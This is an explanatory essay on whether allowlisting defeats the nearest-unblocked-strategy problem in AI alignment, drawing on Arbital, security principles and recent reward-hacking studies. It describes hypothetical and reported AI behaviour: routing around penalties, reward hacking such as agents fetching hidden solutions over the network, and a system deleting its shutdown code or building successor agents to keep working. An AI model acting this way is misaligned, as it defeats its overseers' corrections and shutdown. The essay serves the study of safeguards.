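# Whether allowlisting concepts defeats the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem

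## The cycle of patching and the proposal to reverse the default

The nearest-unblocked-strategy problem is a difficulty in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. It concerns optimizers, which are systems that search many possible plans and pick one that scores very high on some criterion. When designers forbid one bad plan, an optimizer tends to settle on a similar plan that the prohibition does not cover. If they forbid that plan too, the same thing may happen again. One proposed solution is to reverse the default, so that the system uses only plans and goal instances close to examples that people have approved and refuses everything else.

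The online post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a rule against breaking white vases. On the next run the robot breaks a blue one, so the owner adds a rule about blue vases, then one about red vases, and eventually one about black vases with cloisonné enamel. The robot is a modest optimizer whose score presumably rewards finishing quickly, and the quick routes run close to the vases. The owner's growing list is a blocklist (a blacklist in older texts), which permits everything except what it lists.

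An allowlist, or whitelist, has the opposite default. It blocks everything except what it lists or what falls under an approved concept. For the robot, this could be a map of the strips of floor where it may drive. A vase in a colour nobody thought of is then safe as long as it stands outside those strips, but the robot also can't clean the dust around it. A blocklist and an allowlist can agree on every case that anyone has considered and still differ on a new one, which the blocklist lets through and the allowlist stops. In computer security, these defaults are called "default permit" and "default deny". Marcus Ranum's essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* describes an arms race with attackers as a clear symptom of default permit.

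### The happiness story

The best-known AI example is a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment, in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital, a website meant to succeed Wikipedia, ended in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates Arbital's alignment texts to about 2015–2017.

In the story, programmers give a system the goal of human happiness, which it scores by the state of people's brains. At first the system organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers add computing power, it can conceive of more plans, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the system administers heroin. Its top plan then becomes giving people cocaine. After they penalize the other prohibited drugs, its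 top plan becomes researching a new drug that isn't on any list.

The programmers eventually find a category broad enough to cover the system's forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone. The system then plans to build a separate machine that administers the heroin, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. The programmers add a penalty on persuasion, the system returns to the garbage, and all seems well. But its capability keeps growing until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Another plan then becomes feasible, which is to alter human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and to look after the twitching bodies.

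Yudkowsky deliberately makes the story easy for the programmers. Until the last step, they see every bad plan before it happens, and the system lets them change how it scores plans and does not deceive them. The story also doesn't require the system to be malicious. An earlier draft, "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor", still in the edit history on LessWrong, states that the system has no hidden wish for the forbidden feature. When the programmers block the top-ranked plan, the next one takes its place.

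Arbital gives the pattern in symbols. At round i, the system scores plans with Uᵢ, and the highest-scoring plan it can attain is Xᵢ, which people find undesirable. They write a penalty Pᵢ to cover Xᵢ. In the simplest version, the new score Uᵢ₊₁ is Uᵢ minus 100 for plans that fall under Pᵢ and Uᵢ for all others.

The problem comes from the second half of that definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heroin scores 95, cocaine 93 and telling jokes 20. After the penalty, heroin scores −5, but cocaine still scores 93 and jokes still score 20. For jokes to win, the programmers would have to penalize every plan that scores above 20, including those no one has thought of yet.

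A neighbouring plan can become the highest-scoring option in two ways. The system may already be able to find it, as when the system in the story recalculates and settles on paying people to administer the heroin. Or the system may find it later, because greater capability enlarges the set of plans it considers while the penalties stay the same. Because of this second possibility, the quiet spell with the garbage is weak evidence of safety. It shows only that the patches cover the high-scoring plans the system can find at that stage. Arbital's *Patch resistance* draws the general lesson that whatever designers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

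### Three preconditions

Yudkowsky names three preconditions for the argument, so it does not apply to every system with a list of prohibitions. Patching can succeed if any one of the preconditions is not met.

One is a search that still favours whatever the old plan was good for. If a plan was attractive because it led to a goal that is still in place, similar plans are likely to lead there too. Arbital gives a second example, involving a shutdown button. The system deletes its shutdown code because it can achieve more if it keeps running. When the designers penalize the deletion, it writes a function that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalize running after a shutdown, it builds a separate agent to carry on the work while it is technically off. All of these plans serve the same goal, and a system that only repeated a memorized routine would not come up with them.

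Another precondition is a domain too rich to enumerate, which tic-tac-toe is not. Suppose a player's score penalizes playing in the centre. The centre lies on four winning lines, each corner on three, and each side square on two. Anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square does almost the same job as the centre, so one short rule blocks the strategy for good, however strong the player. Nobody can make the same check for heroin, because the chemicals, devices and arrangements that would serve as well are too numerous for a person to list and inspect.

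The third precondition is that the designers have no exact specification of what they value. Richness alone is not enough. Chess is rich, and no human player can say exactly which moves are good, but a chess program has an exact definition of a won game, so its programmers do not face an endless series of patches about which positions are desirable. (Yudkowsky allows for a partial exception. If a weak early program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons, forbidding that might well send the queen to the left edge.) Designers have no exact definition of human happiness comparable to the definition of checkmate.

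According to Arbital, this is hard to see because people compress complicated concepts into short phrases. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated shape. Similarly, "do this, only not in some weird worthless way" feels like one simple instruction. If designers could convey everything that "worthless" covers, that instruction would be enough and they would need no patches. Otherwise, each patch constrains only a few of the respects in which a plan can go wrong.

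An obvious reply, made in the post about the vases, is that the robot could learn from the patches. Given rules about white, blue and red vases, it should work out that the owner does not want broken vases. The post also raises the much larger hope that a system might infer from patches such as not vacuuming the cat and not using bleach on paintings that it should not imprison small children. This approach would keep the permissive default and rely on generalization to fill in the blocklist. It seems plainly right for vases, but the post leaves open whether a deep enough set of examples exists for the larger hope, and whether the system could learn from them without learning to manipulate the human instead. Its author later commented that they no longer really agreed with the post. The third precondition is again the obstacle, because the system has to infer the complicated thing from a limited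 number of cases.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher who wrote for Arbital, objected to the framing in the comments. He agreed that maximizing an explicit goal minus a set of ad hoc penalties looked doomed, but he took this as a reason to drop such designs and expected that most reasonable people would. Yudkowsky replied that they might really disagree about whether advanced systems will take the maximum of anything over a rich space of options. He expected that they would, including the systems Christiano had in mind, which choose actions by whether a person would approve of them. The cycle of patching depends on this kind of strong search, and if advanced systems do perform it, an allowlist has to withstand it too.

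### The cycle in practice

Christiano's prediction about people has held up only in part. Malomgré and Simoens proposed patching by penalty as recently as November 2026, in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method lowers a system's learned reward locally around each behaviour that users or automatic checks identify as unwanted. They call it a soft correction and distinguish it from a formal safety shield, which restricts the actions themselves.

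Developers also go through this cycle when they train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks during a single run. Many of these repaired ordinary faults such as crashes and broken tasks, so not all of them were rounds of the cycle Yudkowsky describes. But some blocked ways of scoring without doing the work, and the developers found that models often switched to another way. For instance, when the developers removed published solutions from the history of a software project, some agents fetched them over the network. The developers then wrote network rules that allow named destinations and deny all others by default.

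Their experience also supports the third precondition by showing what happens when it doesn't hold. The fixes that lasted targeted the underlying property, such as whether a program was written from scratch, rather than the latest symptom. The cycle can stop when designers can state exactly what they want and check for it.

The cycle of patching can also appear to stop. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers of a model called MiMo had an agent search their training tasks for exploits, repaired what it found, and repeated this until it found none in any of them. This work is useful, but it resembles the quiet spell in the happiness story, because the result holds for a searcher of that agent's ability and a better one might find more.

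Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran the cycle deliberately. They trained language models inside simulated regulations, wrote a new rule against each successful loophole, and let training continue. In five environments they extended this to 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. In a separate test, larger penalties delayed the first loophole more than they reduced the number found. The institutions were simulations, and many of the patches addressed the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hasty patches, like those in the happiness story, than about the best rules careful regulators could write. Arbital notes a similar pattern in human law, where banning a profitable practice very often leads to a near neighbour that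 barely satisfies the letter of the law.

### Reversing the default

Yudkowsky's article closes by recommending that AI systems operate within "conservative categories containing actively whitelisted strategies and goal instantiations". A conservative category, roughly, fits the approved examples and accepts as little else as possible. The recommendation covers both the means and the result, so a system asked for a burrito should make something close to the burritos people have approved, in something like the usual way. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a system that works in the space of all conceivable policies minus some forbidden categories, a space that keeps expanding as the system becomes more capable.

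To state what the proposal has to achieve, let the permitted region, A, be the set of plans or objects that the system's rule or classifier accepts, and let the acceptable set, G, be those that the people concerned would accept if they fully understood them. Under a blocklist, A is everything conceivable except the listed items, while under an allowlist, A contains only the listed items and whatever falls under the approved concepts. G is the same under either rule, and nobody has written it down. If designers could write it down exactly, the third precondition would fail and they could give G to the system directly.

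A false positive is something in A but not in G, meaning that the rule accepts it although people would reject it. When the programmers had penalized only heroin, cocaine was a false positive. The opposite mistake is a plan in G but not in A, which makes the system less useful because it rejects something people would have liked. People who use allowlists accept more mistakes of this second kind in the hope of having fewer false positives.

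The optimizer then picks the highest-scoring plan in A. If A lies wholly inside G, that plan is acceptable no matter what the optimizer is maximizing or how hard it searches. The guarantee requires that A contain no false positives. If A contains even one, the outcome depends on how that one scores. In the invented numbers from before, if an allowlist contains a thousand harmless plans that score 20 or less and a single overlooked plan that scores 93, the optimizer picks the overlooked plan.

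A narrow rule can still allow the plans that started the cycle of patching. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a system that produces smiles only through causes resembling the existing causes of smiles. Such a system would not invent a new drug, but it might administer an existing one, and the article's example is heroin. The article fairly presents this as closer to the intended goal than filling the world with microscopic smiling faces, but does not call it a solution. So the first bad plan in the happiness story could lie inside A from the beginning. Whether the proposal defeats the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem therefore depends on whether confining the search to A keeps the chosen plan inside G.

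## The argument for default-deny, premise by premise

Yudkowsky recommends allowlisting in a single sentence and does not lay out the argument for it in steps. It probably runs something like this:

1. Designers cannot list every bad plan.
2. They can show the system examples of good plans.
3. They can draw a rule around those examples so that the permitted region, A, lies inside the acceptable set, G.
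4. The search can choose only from A.

So no search, however strong, ends on a plan outside G.

The inference is valid. By premise 4, any plan x the search selects belongs to A, and by premise 3, everything in A belongs to G, so x belongs to G. Neither step depends on what the system is maximizing or how hard it searches. In the happiness story, the new plans that the system found with extra computing power would have been refused by default. Arbital presents this as a hope that a conservative optimizer would keep to its whitelisted kinds of option "even if large new sections of planning space opened up".

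The deduction depends only on premises 3 and 4. Someone who could list every bad plan could write a blocklist whose permitted region lay inside G, and the same two steps would prove it safe. Premise 1 is the reason for not attempting this. Premise 2 is the reason for thinking that an allowlist would leave the system something to do. Premise 3 doesn't guarantee that, because a rule that refuses everything also satisfies it (an empty A lies inside any G). Premises 1 and 2 are easy to accept, at least for tasks that people already know how to do.

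### What an omission costs

There is a reason to prefer an allowlist even before anyone has shown that A lies inside G. Any list that people write will leave something out, and an omission from a blocklist allows a harm, while an omission from an allowlist only removes an option. For example, a cleaning robot breaks a vase if its owner left that colour of vase off the blocklist, but leaves a strip of floor dusty if the owner left that strip off the allowlist.

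Default-deny has been a design principle in computer security for decades. Saltzer and Schroeder, in their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call it "fail-safe defaults" and credit it to E. Glaser in 1965. They expect the designers of any large system to give some objects too little thought, so the default for those objects matters. They add that a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which the person refused soon notices, while a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The second kind of mistake looks even worse with an optimizer, because a strong search normally tries every option open to it.

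The asymmetry applies only to omissions. An allowlist can also contain a wrong entry or an approved concept that is too broad, and either one lets harm through unnoticed, just as a gap in a blocklist does. In one test in *Sapien* (2026), a list of permitted tools blocked only about a third of the attacks that targeted tools an AI agent needed for its task.

The asymmetry also holds only if refusing is safe. A cleaning robot can stop safely, but a system that stops halfway through landing an aircraft could crash it. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves count denying access to an authorized user as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside the unauthorized release and modification of information.

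The options an allowlist rules out may also be the ones people wanted the system for. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano expects that in the long run people will want AI to do tasks in ways no human would think of. An allowlist drawn around human examples refuses many of those. Arbital suggests that the system could reduce this loss by flagging an unusual step and asking the user, for example if making a burrito with a nanomachine really would have fewer side effects than any ordinary method. The user would have to answer a question, but could still approve an option the allowlist had omitted.

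So the asymmetry is a good reason to err on the side of refusal. It doesn't establish premise 3, because a designer can err on that side and still allow something terrible.

### Whether A can lie inside G

Yudkowsky tests conservatism on one of the earliest alignment proposals, which was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of the outcomes it should bring about. In his slightly improved version, the AI learns about the faces in the world that cause its camera images, so it can't succeed by feeding itself pictures of smiles. But the simplest concept that separates smiles from everything else in the training data may not specify size or material. Tiny molecular smiley faces would then count as smiles, and the available matter is enough to make far more of them than of people.

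A concept that is both simple and conservative would stay closer to the examples. In Arbital's version, it covers only smiles that belong to actual human heads experiencing pleasure. This is an improvement because it excludes molecular faces without anyone having to think of them first.

Conservative planning then narrows the means. It rules out synthesizing living heads with nanotechnology, but still allows heroin and breeding more humans through pregnancy. The outcome is real people who smile from pleasure, which fully satisfies the concept, but hardly anyone would accept it. A is much smaller than before but is still not contained in G.

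The heroin gets through partly because "conservative" can mean two things here. A plan can resemble the usual ways of producing a result, or it can resemble plans that people have approved. Heroin already makes people smile, so it passes the test of usual causes. The test of approved plans might stop it if all the approved smiles came from jokes and birthday parties, but it might not if one came from a hospital patient who had just had a morphine injection. Heroin is a close chemical relative of morphine, and a nurse could give it with the same syringe. The hospital case is acceptable because of the patient's pain and consent, the dose, and what happens over the following months, none of which is visible in the smile.

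Examples might convey what people value without anyone stating it. Arbital illustrates this hope with burritos. Suppose designers try to teach "not poisonous" through bad examples. A system shown a burrito containing botulinum toxin may still fail to rule out ricin, and if they add a ricin example, it may still fail to rule out radioactive iodine. Good examples could avoid this problem because none of the approved burritos is poisonous, so a system that stays close to them in all respects also avoids poisons that nobody mentioned.

 

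A conservative concept learned from good examples keeps even the dimensions nobody thought of near the values they had in those examples. Patching learns only from bad examples, so it leaves those dimensions free, and an optimizer can push them anywhere.

Every new plan differs from the examples in some way, if only in its date and place, so the concept has to ignore some of what the examples have in common. For example, every approved smile may have come from someone who was indoors and had agreed to whatever caused it. People know at once that the agreement matters and being indoors doesn't. A system that requires every shared feature can do nothing new, and one that requires only the simple features may well require being indoors and ignore consent.

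Taylor et al. (2016) describe a simpler version of the problem. Designers want a system to put food in a room, so they place objects on a scale in front of a camera and have a person label the readings. An object would get the same labels as a sandwich if it weighed the same and looked like one from where the camera and the person are, so the data "suggest, but do not precisely specify" the goal. Taylor et al. are also unsure whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, that is, whether there is a single good notion between the simplest concept and the smallest one.

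Premise 3 therefore seems most plausible where an outcome's value depends on physical features that the examples share, as it largely does with burritos, and much weaker where the value depends on consent or on what happens afterwards. Yudkowsky does not claim to have established the premise. He warns in Arbital that if designers rely on conservatism to prevent disasters, it becomes a "mission-critical component" that must have no loopholes. He thinks its central notion might be simple enough to have none, but that a conservative concept might still include some dangerous instances that a strong search could find.

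### What sits outside the filter

Premise 4 is needed because a filter restricts only what passes through it. The premise is easy to overlook because it sounds like a description of what a filter does. Saltzer and Schroeder have a principle for this too, "complete mediation", which requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers might be tempted to make exceptions. They are also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because someone's authority may have changed since.

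The power to change the rule may be outside the filter. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. To answer that, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the file's access rule, whether O'Hara can change who may change that rule, and so on up.

Their simplest hardware example shows how designers can close off this route. The allowlist is a range of memory addresses held in a register, and the hardware checks every memory reference a program makes against it. This would protect nothing if any program could load a new range into the register, so the hardware accepts a new range only while a special bit is on. A user program can turn that bit on only by handing control to a trusted program, the supervisor, at a planned entry point. The same memory check keeps user programs out of the supervisor's own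 tables.

Present-day AI agents are often looser. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) reports that users can typically edit the lists of allowed and forbidden commands in command-line agents, sometimes while the agent is running. The proposal to flag unusual steps is loose in a subtler way. If a user's approval can add a new plan to A, an optimizer may do well by picking plans that users will approve, or by describing plans in ways that get approval. Arbital concedes that flagging "would have the standard problems with user checking".

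The process that proposes plans may sit outside the filter as well. Before it has a finished plan to submit, a system decides which calculations to run and perhaps which information to fetch. A filter that examines only finished plans misses these choices, some of which can have effects of their own. Extending the filter to these choices helps, but it can't cover every step. Christiano discusses a similar regress in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, about a system that checks its choices against a person's approval. Working out whether the person would approve requires moving data between registers. If each of those moves needed its own approval, the system would never get started, so some steps have to happen just because they come next in the program.

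So premise 4 can't be true of everything the system does. It has to mean that nothing outside the filter can produce a bad outcome, and designers need a separate reason to believe that. Saltzer and Schroeder want protection mechanisms to be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. Nobody can inspect a large neural network that way, so an allowlist whose proposer or classifier is one needs some other support.

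Yudkowsky's later writing does extend the filter to the system's internal workings. In *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he mentions that he is writing a list of principles, as part of a work of fiction, for building a powerful AI that carries out one limited task without destroying the world. The list appears in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, whose title refers to the fictional world. One principle is that every part of the system that draws a boundary, inside itself or in the outside world, should work by "ruling things in". Another is that the parts that check whether a solution is safe should be separate from the parts that search for solutions. Whitelisting is only one of more than a dozen principles, and another forbids any part of the system to look for the best solution where an adequate one will do, so the proposal is far from resting entirely on premises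 3 and 4.

### Dropping the maximizer

The argument so far assumes a strong search that has to be constrained. Christiano would rather not build one. In the comments on Arbital, he objected to goals patched with penalties, and he didn't expect any other ad hoc proxy for what people care about to do much better. He concluded that if people can't define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximize something explicitly defined. On this view, an allowlist around a maximizer is presumably another patch on a design that people should abandon.

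His best-known alternative is the approval-directed agent. In Arbital's example, an agent called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh would think good, even if Arthur can see better ones. This is somewhat like default-deny, because Arthur does not choose plans whose merits Hugh could not recognize.

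Christiano's main argument for the design is that it fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and would rate actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, and Hugh soon notices. But a maximizer with a slightly wrong goal has reason to hide the mistake and work against its users.

Arthur's caution still depends on how Hugh assigns the ratings. Suppose that Arthur can drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing or go the long way round, and that he believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to the other, driving over the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. One of Christiano's fixes brings the asymmetry that makes allowlists attractive into the ratings, by having Hugh rate a collapse very badly and needless caution only slightly below the best. If Hugh rates a needless detour at 0.995 (an invented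 number), the detour's expected rating is about 0.995, so Arthur takes it.

Yudkowsky doubted that such an agent would really avoid maximizing. The recipe tells Arthur to take the highest-rated action, and with enough possible actions, that might be one Hugh has misunderstood. Christiano accepts that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take such actions. He proposes making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would not look for Hugh's errors, because Hugh would not approve of the search. Christiano says the most important open question about the idea is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent like this without goal-directed behaviour emerging.

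Christiano also worried about building agents by black-box search, which tries out many possible agents and keeps those that behave well in tests, though he thought people were, fortunately, unlikely to do this. Reinforcement learning on scored tasks, which developers now use widely, is uncomfortably similar. So Christiano may well be right about what people should build, but developers still need something that withstands strong search.

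His general position still has defenders. *how human like do safe ai motivations need to be* responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and grants that their concern has real force. But it argues that people don't need to build systems whose long-term goals they would be happy to see "optimized extremely hard", and it makes this claim most confidently for AIs of intermediate ability. If that is right, premise 3 matters less, because a few false positives in A do little damage when no system is searching for them.

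### Learning from a few prohibitions

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the post about the vases and later distanced himself from it, keeps the search but questions whether premise 1 matters. Designers may not need to list every bad plan if the system can extend a short list by itself.

One commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* supported this idea by observing that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with a clause for each colour. Another replied that this helps only when the unwanted rule is the complicated one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the reward is that it comes from the button, and a system that learns this will try to get the button pressed by any means.

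Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, gives a more careful version. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.) He proposes that the system treat a prohibition as information about what people want, and account for people's tendency to be overconfident when they state it. The system would then read "avoid X" as "someone is telling me to avoid X", which is also evidence about things other than X.

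Armstrong's example is a robot on a grid that loses 1 point for each turn before it reaches a flag and 100 points for running over a baby. With only those penalties, it avoids the baby but crushes the vases. Armstrong then has the system generalize from some labelled objects, and it learns that people value about one object in six, at a tenth of the value of a baby. Crushing an unknown object now means a one-in-six chance of losing 10 points. The best route takes nine turns and crushes two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3.

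To illustrate overconfidence, suppose that people would, in hindsight, value one object in three, but they first tell the robot one in twelve. After it crushes too many things, they raise the figure to one in nine, then to one in six, and stop there. The robot infers that they keep guessing too low and adopts an estimate of one in three. The expected score of the old route drops to about −15.7, so the robot switches to a route that risks only one unknown object. If it learned that people valued even more of the objects, it would take the longest and safest route.

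Here an unknown object carries a penalty, where an allowlist would ban it. When the penalty is high enough, the robot behaves much as it would under default-deny, based on a few prohibitions and a record of people's mistakes. But a larger reward can outweigh the penalty, so the robot would go back to crushing things if reaching the flag a few turns sooner were worth 50 points. Under an allowlist, no reward could make it choose a plan outside A.

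Wei Dai, another commenter on alignment, asked how the system would discover a harm that people had left out of their uncertainty altogether. For example, people might tell the system with complete confidence that some kind of computation has zero value when it is in fact terrible. Armstrong replied that this last part of the proposal was "more aspirational" and underdeveloped. The post includes the caveat that the system would need a model rich enough to contain all human uncertainty, including kinds that nobody has yet put into words. In the grid world, the designers had already defined harm as crushing an object, so the robot only had to learn how many objects mattered.

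## Learning a narrow concept from examples

Few useful allowlists are literal lists. A system that makes burritos has to make ones nobody has approved yet, so it has to learn a concept of an acceptable burrito from examples. A conservative concept has to fit those examples narrowly, but in Arbital's account it also has to be fairly simple.

Arbital illustrates this with a guessing game. One player thinks of a set of numbers and tells the other that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but it also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which have little in common with the examples besides being odd. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and accepts only nine numbers. "All primes between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and accepts seven numbers. A rule that accepts only the four positive examples is useless to a system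 that has to come up with a new number.

Which concept is simplest can depend on the concepts a learner already has. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* asked whether the exact list is really more complicated than the rule about primes. The rule is short for someone who already has the concept of a prime, but listing the four numbers is shorter for someone who would have to define "prime" first. So two systems with different background concepts could draw different conservative boundaries around the same examples.

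The burrito problem is the same game, except that a mistake can be dangerous. The task is to get an AI to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. The AI sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a sixth burrito. A very loose rule, such as "looks like a burrito and consists mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen", may separate the two groups, but a burrito full of botulinum toxin also satisfies it. A rule that accepts only the exact molecular arrangements of the five burritos excludes the toxin, but it also excludes any sixth burrito.

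Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the same difficulty with screwdrivers in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system sees scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest concept that fits these examples may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which could be cheaper to make. The smallest concept that fits includes only the 10,000 originals, and the system can't duplicate any of them to the precision of the scan. Training the system until a second system can no longer tell its screwdrivers from the originals doesn't help much, because detecting a slightly different shade of paint is easier than mixing the original shade.

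### The object and its appearance

The concept's boundary also has to be drawn around the causes of the sensor readings, as in the improved proposal about smiles. A poisonous burrito and a safe one can produce identical camera images, so a narrow boundary around images doesn't exclude the poisonous one.

This problem already occurs with ordinary robots. A commenter on Arbital relays a case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, whose group showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognize success, and then had it try to produce what it recognized as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. The commenter thought that the group fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints. Adding sensors is the natural remedy, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that it will keep working as systems become better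 at fooling them.

They sketch an alternative, using the example of a system that should put a sandwich in a room. The system would summarize each state in a short list of numbers that lets it predict its future observations. A real sandwich and a printed photograph of one may look the same now, but they look different once the camera moves, so their summaries should differ. The system would then aim for a state whose summary is close to that of a state in which a person had certainly put a sandwich in the room.

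This fails if the system can plug its sensors into a virtual reality that responds correctly to every movement of the camera. Taylor and colleagues suggest also requiring the summary to change slowly. Just before entering the virtual reality, the system could still look around and find no sandwich, so a slowly changing summary could not suddenly become that of a room with a sandwich. They think the idea is worth exploring but have not worked it out formally.

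### Training for caution

Suppose the system does have the right objects in view. The most familiar way to make a classifier cautious is to penalize false positives heavily. A commenter on Arbital proposed roughly this loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

100(1 − λ)(false positive rate) + (1 − λ)(false negative rate) + λ(complexity)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to simplicity. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, one false positive carries the same penalty as 100 wrong refusals, so the classifier should accept an object only if it is at least about 99% likely to be good.

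Giving false positives a large weight works if the bad examples in training resemble the bad objects that the system will come across later. If none of the five non-burritos is a poisoned burrito, a rule that accepts poisoned burritos has a false positive rate of zero on the training data, so a weight of 100 adds no penalty. Yudkowsky made the related point in the same discussion that training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about, and then the system lacks the information to work out what they meant. Designers can add adversarial examples, which are inputs found by search that a classifier labels wrongly, but these supply only some of the missing cases.

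A designer can instead penalise the classifier for the share of all possible inputs that it accepts, whether or not they appear among the examples. In the number game, this volume penalty favours the rule that accepts only the nine odd numbers over the rule that accepts every odd number, although both classify all seven examples correctly. If the penalty is too large, the classifier scores best by rejecting some of the approved examples too.

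Measuring the volume is easy for a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of simple tests, because the designer can add up the inputs that end at each accepting branch. It is much harder for a neural network that classifies images. Random sampling helps little, because a random grid of pixels almost never looks like anything. The designer could have another network compress the images first and estimate the volume among the compressed versions, but then the penalty doesn't account for whatever the compression leaves out.

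A small volume is also weaker protection than it sounds, because a rule that accepts little of the space may hardly restrict any single feature. With 100 features, a rule that lets each one vary over 90% of its range accepts 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the space, or about 0.003%.

KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", deals with missing information by asking for it. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, start with a set of hypotheses and assume that one of them is true. In the simplest version, the learner discards every hypothesis that conflicts with a label it has seen. It classifies a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it answers "I don't know" and receives the correct label, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. If the set has N hypotheses and the labels are all correct, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer.

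In one example, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the owner doesn't know who they are. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. With 20 patrons, there are more than a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles. So after at most 379 questions, the owner can predict whether any group will have a fight.

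This guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the cases, which matters because an optimizer's choices may look nothing like the training examples. But it depends heavily on the learner's set of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues recount a parable about a neural network that seemed to have learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but all the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on sunny days. A KWIK learner that saw an American tank in sunshine would request help if its hypotheses included one about the type of tank and one about brightness. If all its hypotheses were about brightness, they could all give the same wrong answer.

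Efficient KWIK methods also exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, according to Taylor and colleagues. One extension partly handles cases where the true hypothesis is not in the set, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

Asking can also require far more feedback than refusing. Suppose an object is acceptable if it passes certain items on a checklist of n yes-or-no features, and the learner has to find out which items count. Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK learner, which asks whenever it is unsure, may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, while a learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. For n = 100, this is about 10¹⁵ questions against 101 mistakes. The mistakes are all wrong refusals, because the learner begins with the strictest checklist and relaxes it only when someone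 points out that it has refused something good. Default-deny therefore works very well here, as long as people report the wrong refusals.

### A boundary with no false positives

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could consist of the unambiguously positive cases. On the KWIK approach, these are the cases that every surviving hypothesis accepts. They are easy to find if the hypotheses are boxes. A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature, for instance a weight between 200 and 400 grams and a temperature between 60 and 75 degrees, and accepts an object if all its features are within the limits. The objects that every surviving box accepts are those in the smallest box around the approved examples. Its limits are the lowest and highest values of each feature among the examples.

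Suppose that the acceptable set, G, is itself a box. Every approved example lies in G, so the lowest and highest approved values of each feature fall within G's limits. The smallest box around the examples therefore lies inside G. If designers use that box as the permitted region, A, then premise 3 of the argument for default-deny, that A lies inside G, must be true.

So no search can find a false positive in this region, however strange the plans it considers and however many examples there were. Two approved burritos are enough for safety, though the system may then be unable to make anything that fits between them.

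More examples make the system more useful. Suppose the designers draw their examples independently from the acceptable burritos that people ordinarily make. They want A to refuse at most a share ε of such burritos, and they will tolerate a probability δ of drawing an unlucky sample that misses this target. The number of examples that suffices follows from a short argument:

1. With d features, the box G has 2d faces, two for each feature. Along the inside of each face, mark off a strip that contains a share ε/2d of ordinary burritos.
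2. If at least one example falls in every strip, A reaches into every strip. Whatever A misses then lies in the strips, which together contain at most a share ε.
3. The probability that all m examples miss a particular strip is (1 − ε/2d)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/2d). The probability that they miss at least one of the 2d strips is at most 2d times as large.
4. This is no more than δ if m is at least (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ).

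Schapire and Lai (2014), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, prove this for two features, where the formula becomes (4/ε) ln(4/δ), and note that the argument extends to any number. With ε and δ both at 0.05, about 350 examples are enough for two features, 33,000 for 100 features, and 424,000 for 1,000. Fewer may do. Labeling that many examples would take a long time if a person had to taste every burrito, but the number grows only a little faster than the number of features.

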